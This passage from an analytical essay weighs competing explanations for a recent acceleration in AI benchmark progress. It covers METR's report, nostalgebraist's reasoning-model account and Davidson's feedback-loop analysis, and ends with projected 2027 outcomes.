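Another objection is that the trend did get faster, but for a different reason. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration in the industry's record scores was really an acceleration at OpenAI, the first company to train reasoning models at scale. Anthropic's models showed no speed-up until late 2025, when their slope suddenly doubled and then stayed roughly constant, much as OpenAI's had. On this account, each company sped up once, for the same technical reason.

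This explanation accounts for two similar events with one cause. Nobody credits AI agents with the acceleration at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. The explanation also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers, since a company that is catching up speeds up more than the industry as a whole. METR thinks factors other than AI influenced the acceleration of late 2025.

It also has a weakness. On Anthropic's index, the company was already gaining about 15.5 points a year before its break, the same as the industry's faster rate after April 2024 on Epoch AI's index. If the two indices have similar units, Anthropic was already moving in 2025 at the pace that reasoning models had brought to the rest of the industry, and it then went well beyond that pace. nostalgebraist agrees that Anthropic is now moving faster than OpenAI but attributes this to a higher starting slope.

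METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what has kept the acceleration going than about what started it. METR concluded that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up that remained by October 2026, but the evidence for that conclusion is redacted. Readers who can't see it can still reasonably attribute a good part of the doubling to late adoption of the methods behind reasoning models.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

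The most important question is whether better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, so that the pace keeps rising. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings moderate evidence for this conclusion and strong evidence for the more modest one that AI will soon be able to do all AI research.

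Davidson divides the feedback loop into three stages. In the first, a more capable model supplies more research labor. He thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in capability produced a large increase in useful labor. In the second, more labor has to increase total research output, even if computing power for experiments does not keep pace. Some economists had expected experiments to limit progress almost immediately. A doubling without such a limit is evidence against their view, but the limit could still appear later.

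The third stage is the step from more research to more capable models. Davidson attributes part of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which produced more progress for the same effort. The less someone believes that AI supplied the extra labor, the more of the acceleration they have to attribute to this stage. Davidson argues that faster progress has to make at least one stage look stronger, whichever explanation is correct.

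The loop can also weaken as it runs, because each improvement in algorithms tends to be harder to find than the last. Before AI contributed much, companies made up for this by steadily hiring more researchers and buying more chips. To keep progress at twice the old rate without buying chips any faster, Anthropic needs its total research labor to grow faster than it used to. It cannot hire people much more quickly, so AI has to supply a growing share of that labor. A one-time gain in productivity would speed up progress for a while, but the pace would then fall back toward the old rate.

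METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. In late 2026, people therefore still chose the research questions and judged the results. Anthropic's researchers nonetheless described early signs that AI might soon make such contributions.

The benchmark scores do not yet show compounding. METR compared one period before October 2025 with one period after it, so the comparison shows only one change in the rate of progress. That increase could come from a lasting improvement in methods, which would leave the rate at its new level, whereas a self-reinforcing process would raise it again in the following year.

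| What happened in 2025–26 | Expected gain from October 2026 to October 2027 |
|---|---|
| A one-time jump, after which the old pace returns | About 15 points |
| A lasting change to a faster pace | About 29 points |
| A process that doubles the pace again | About 58 points |

These outcomes differ enough that another year of scores could distinguish them, if the tests can still measure progress. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. If the benchmarks behind the AECI saturate in 2027, the measured rate could fall even as Anthropic's research keeps speeding up.
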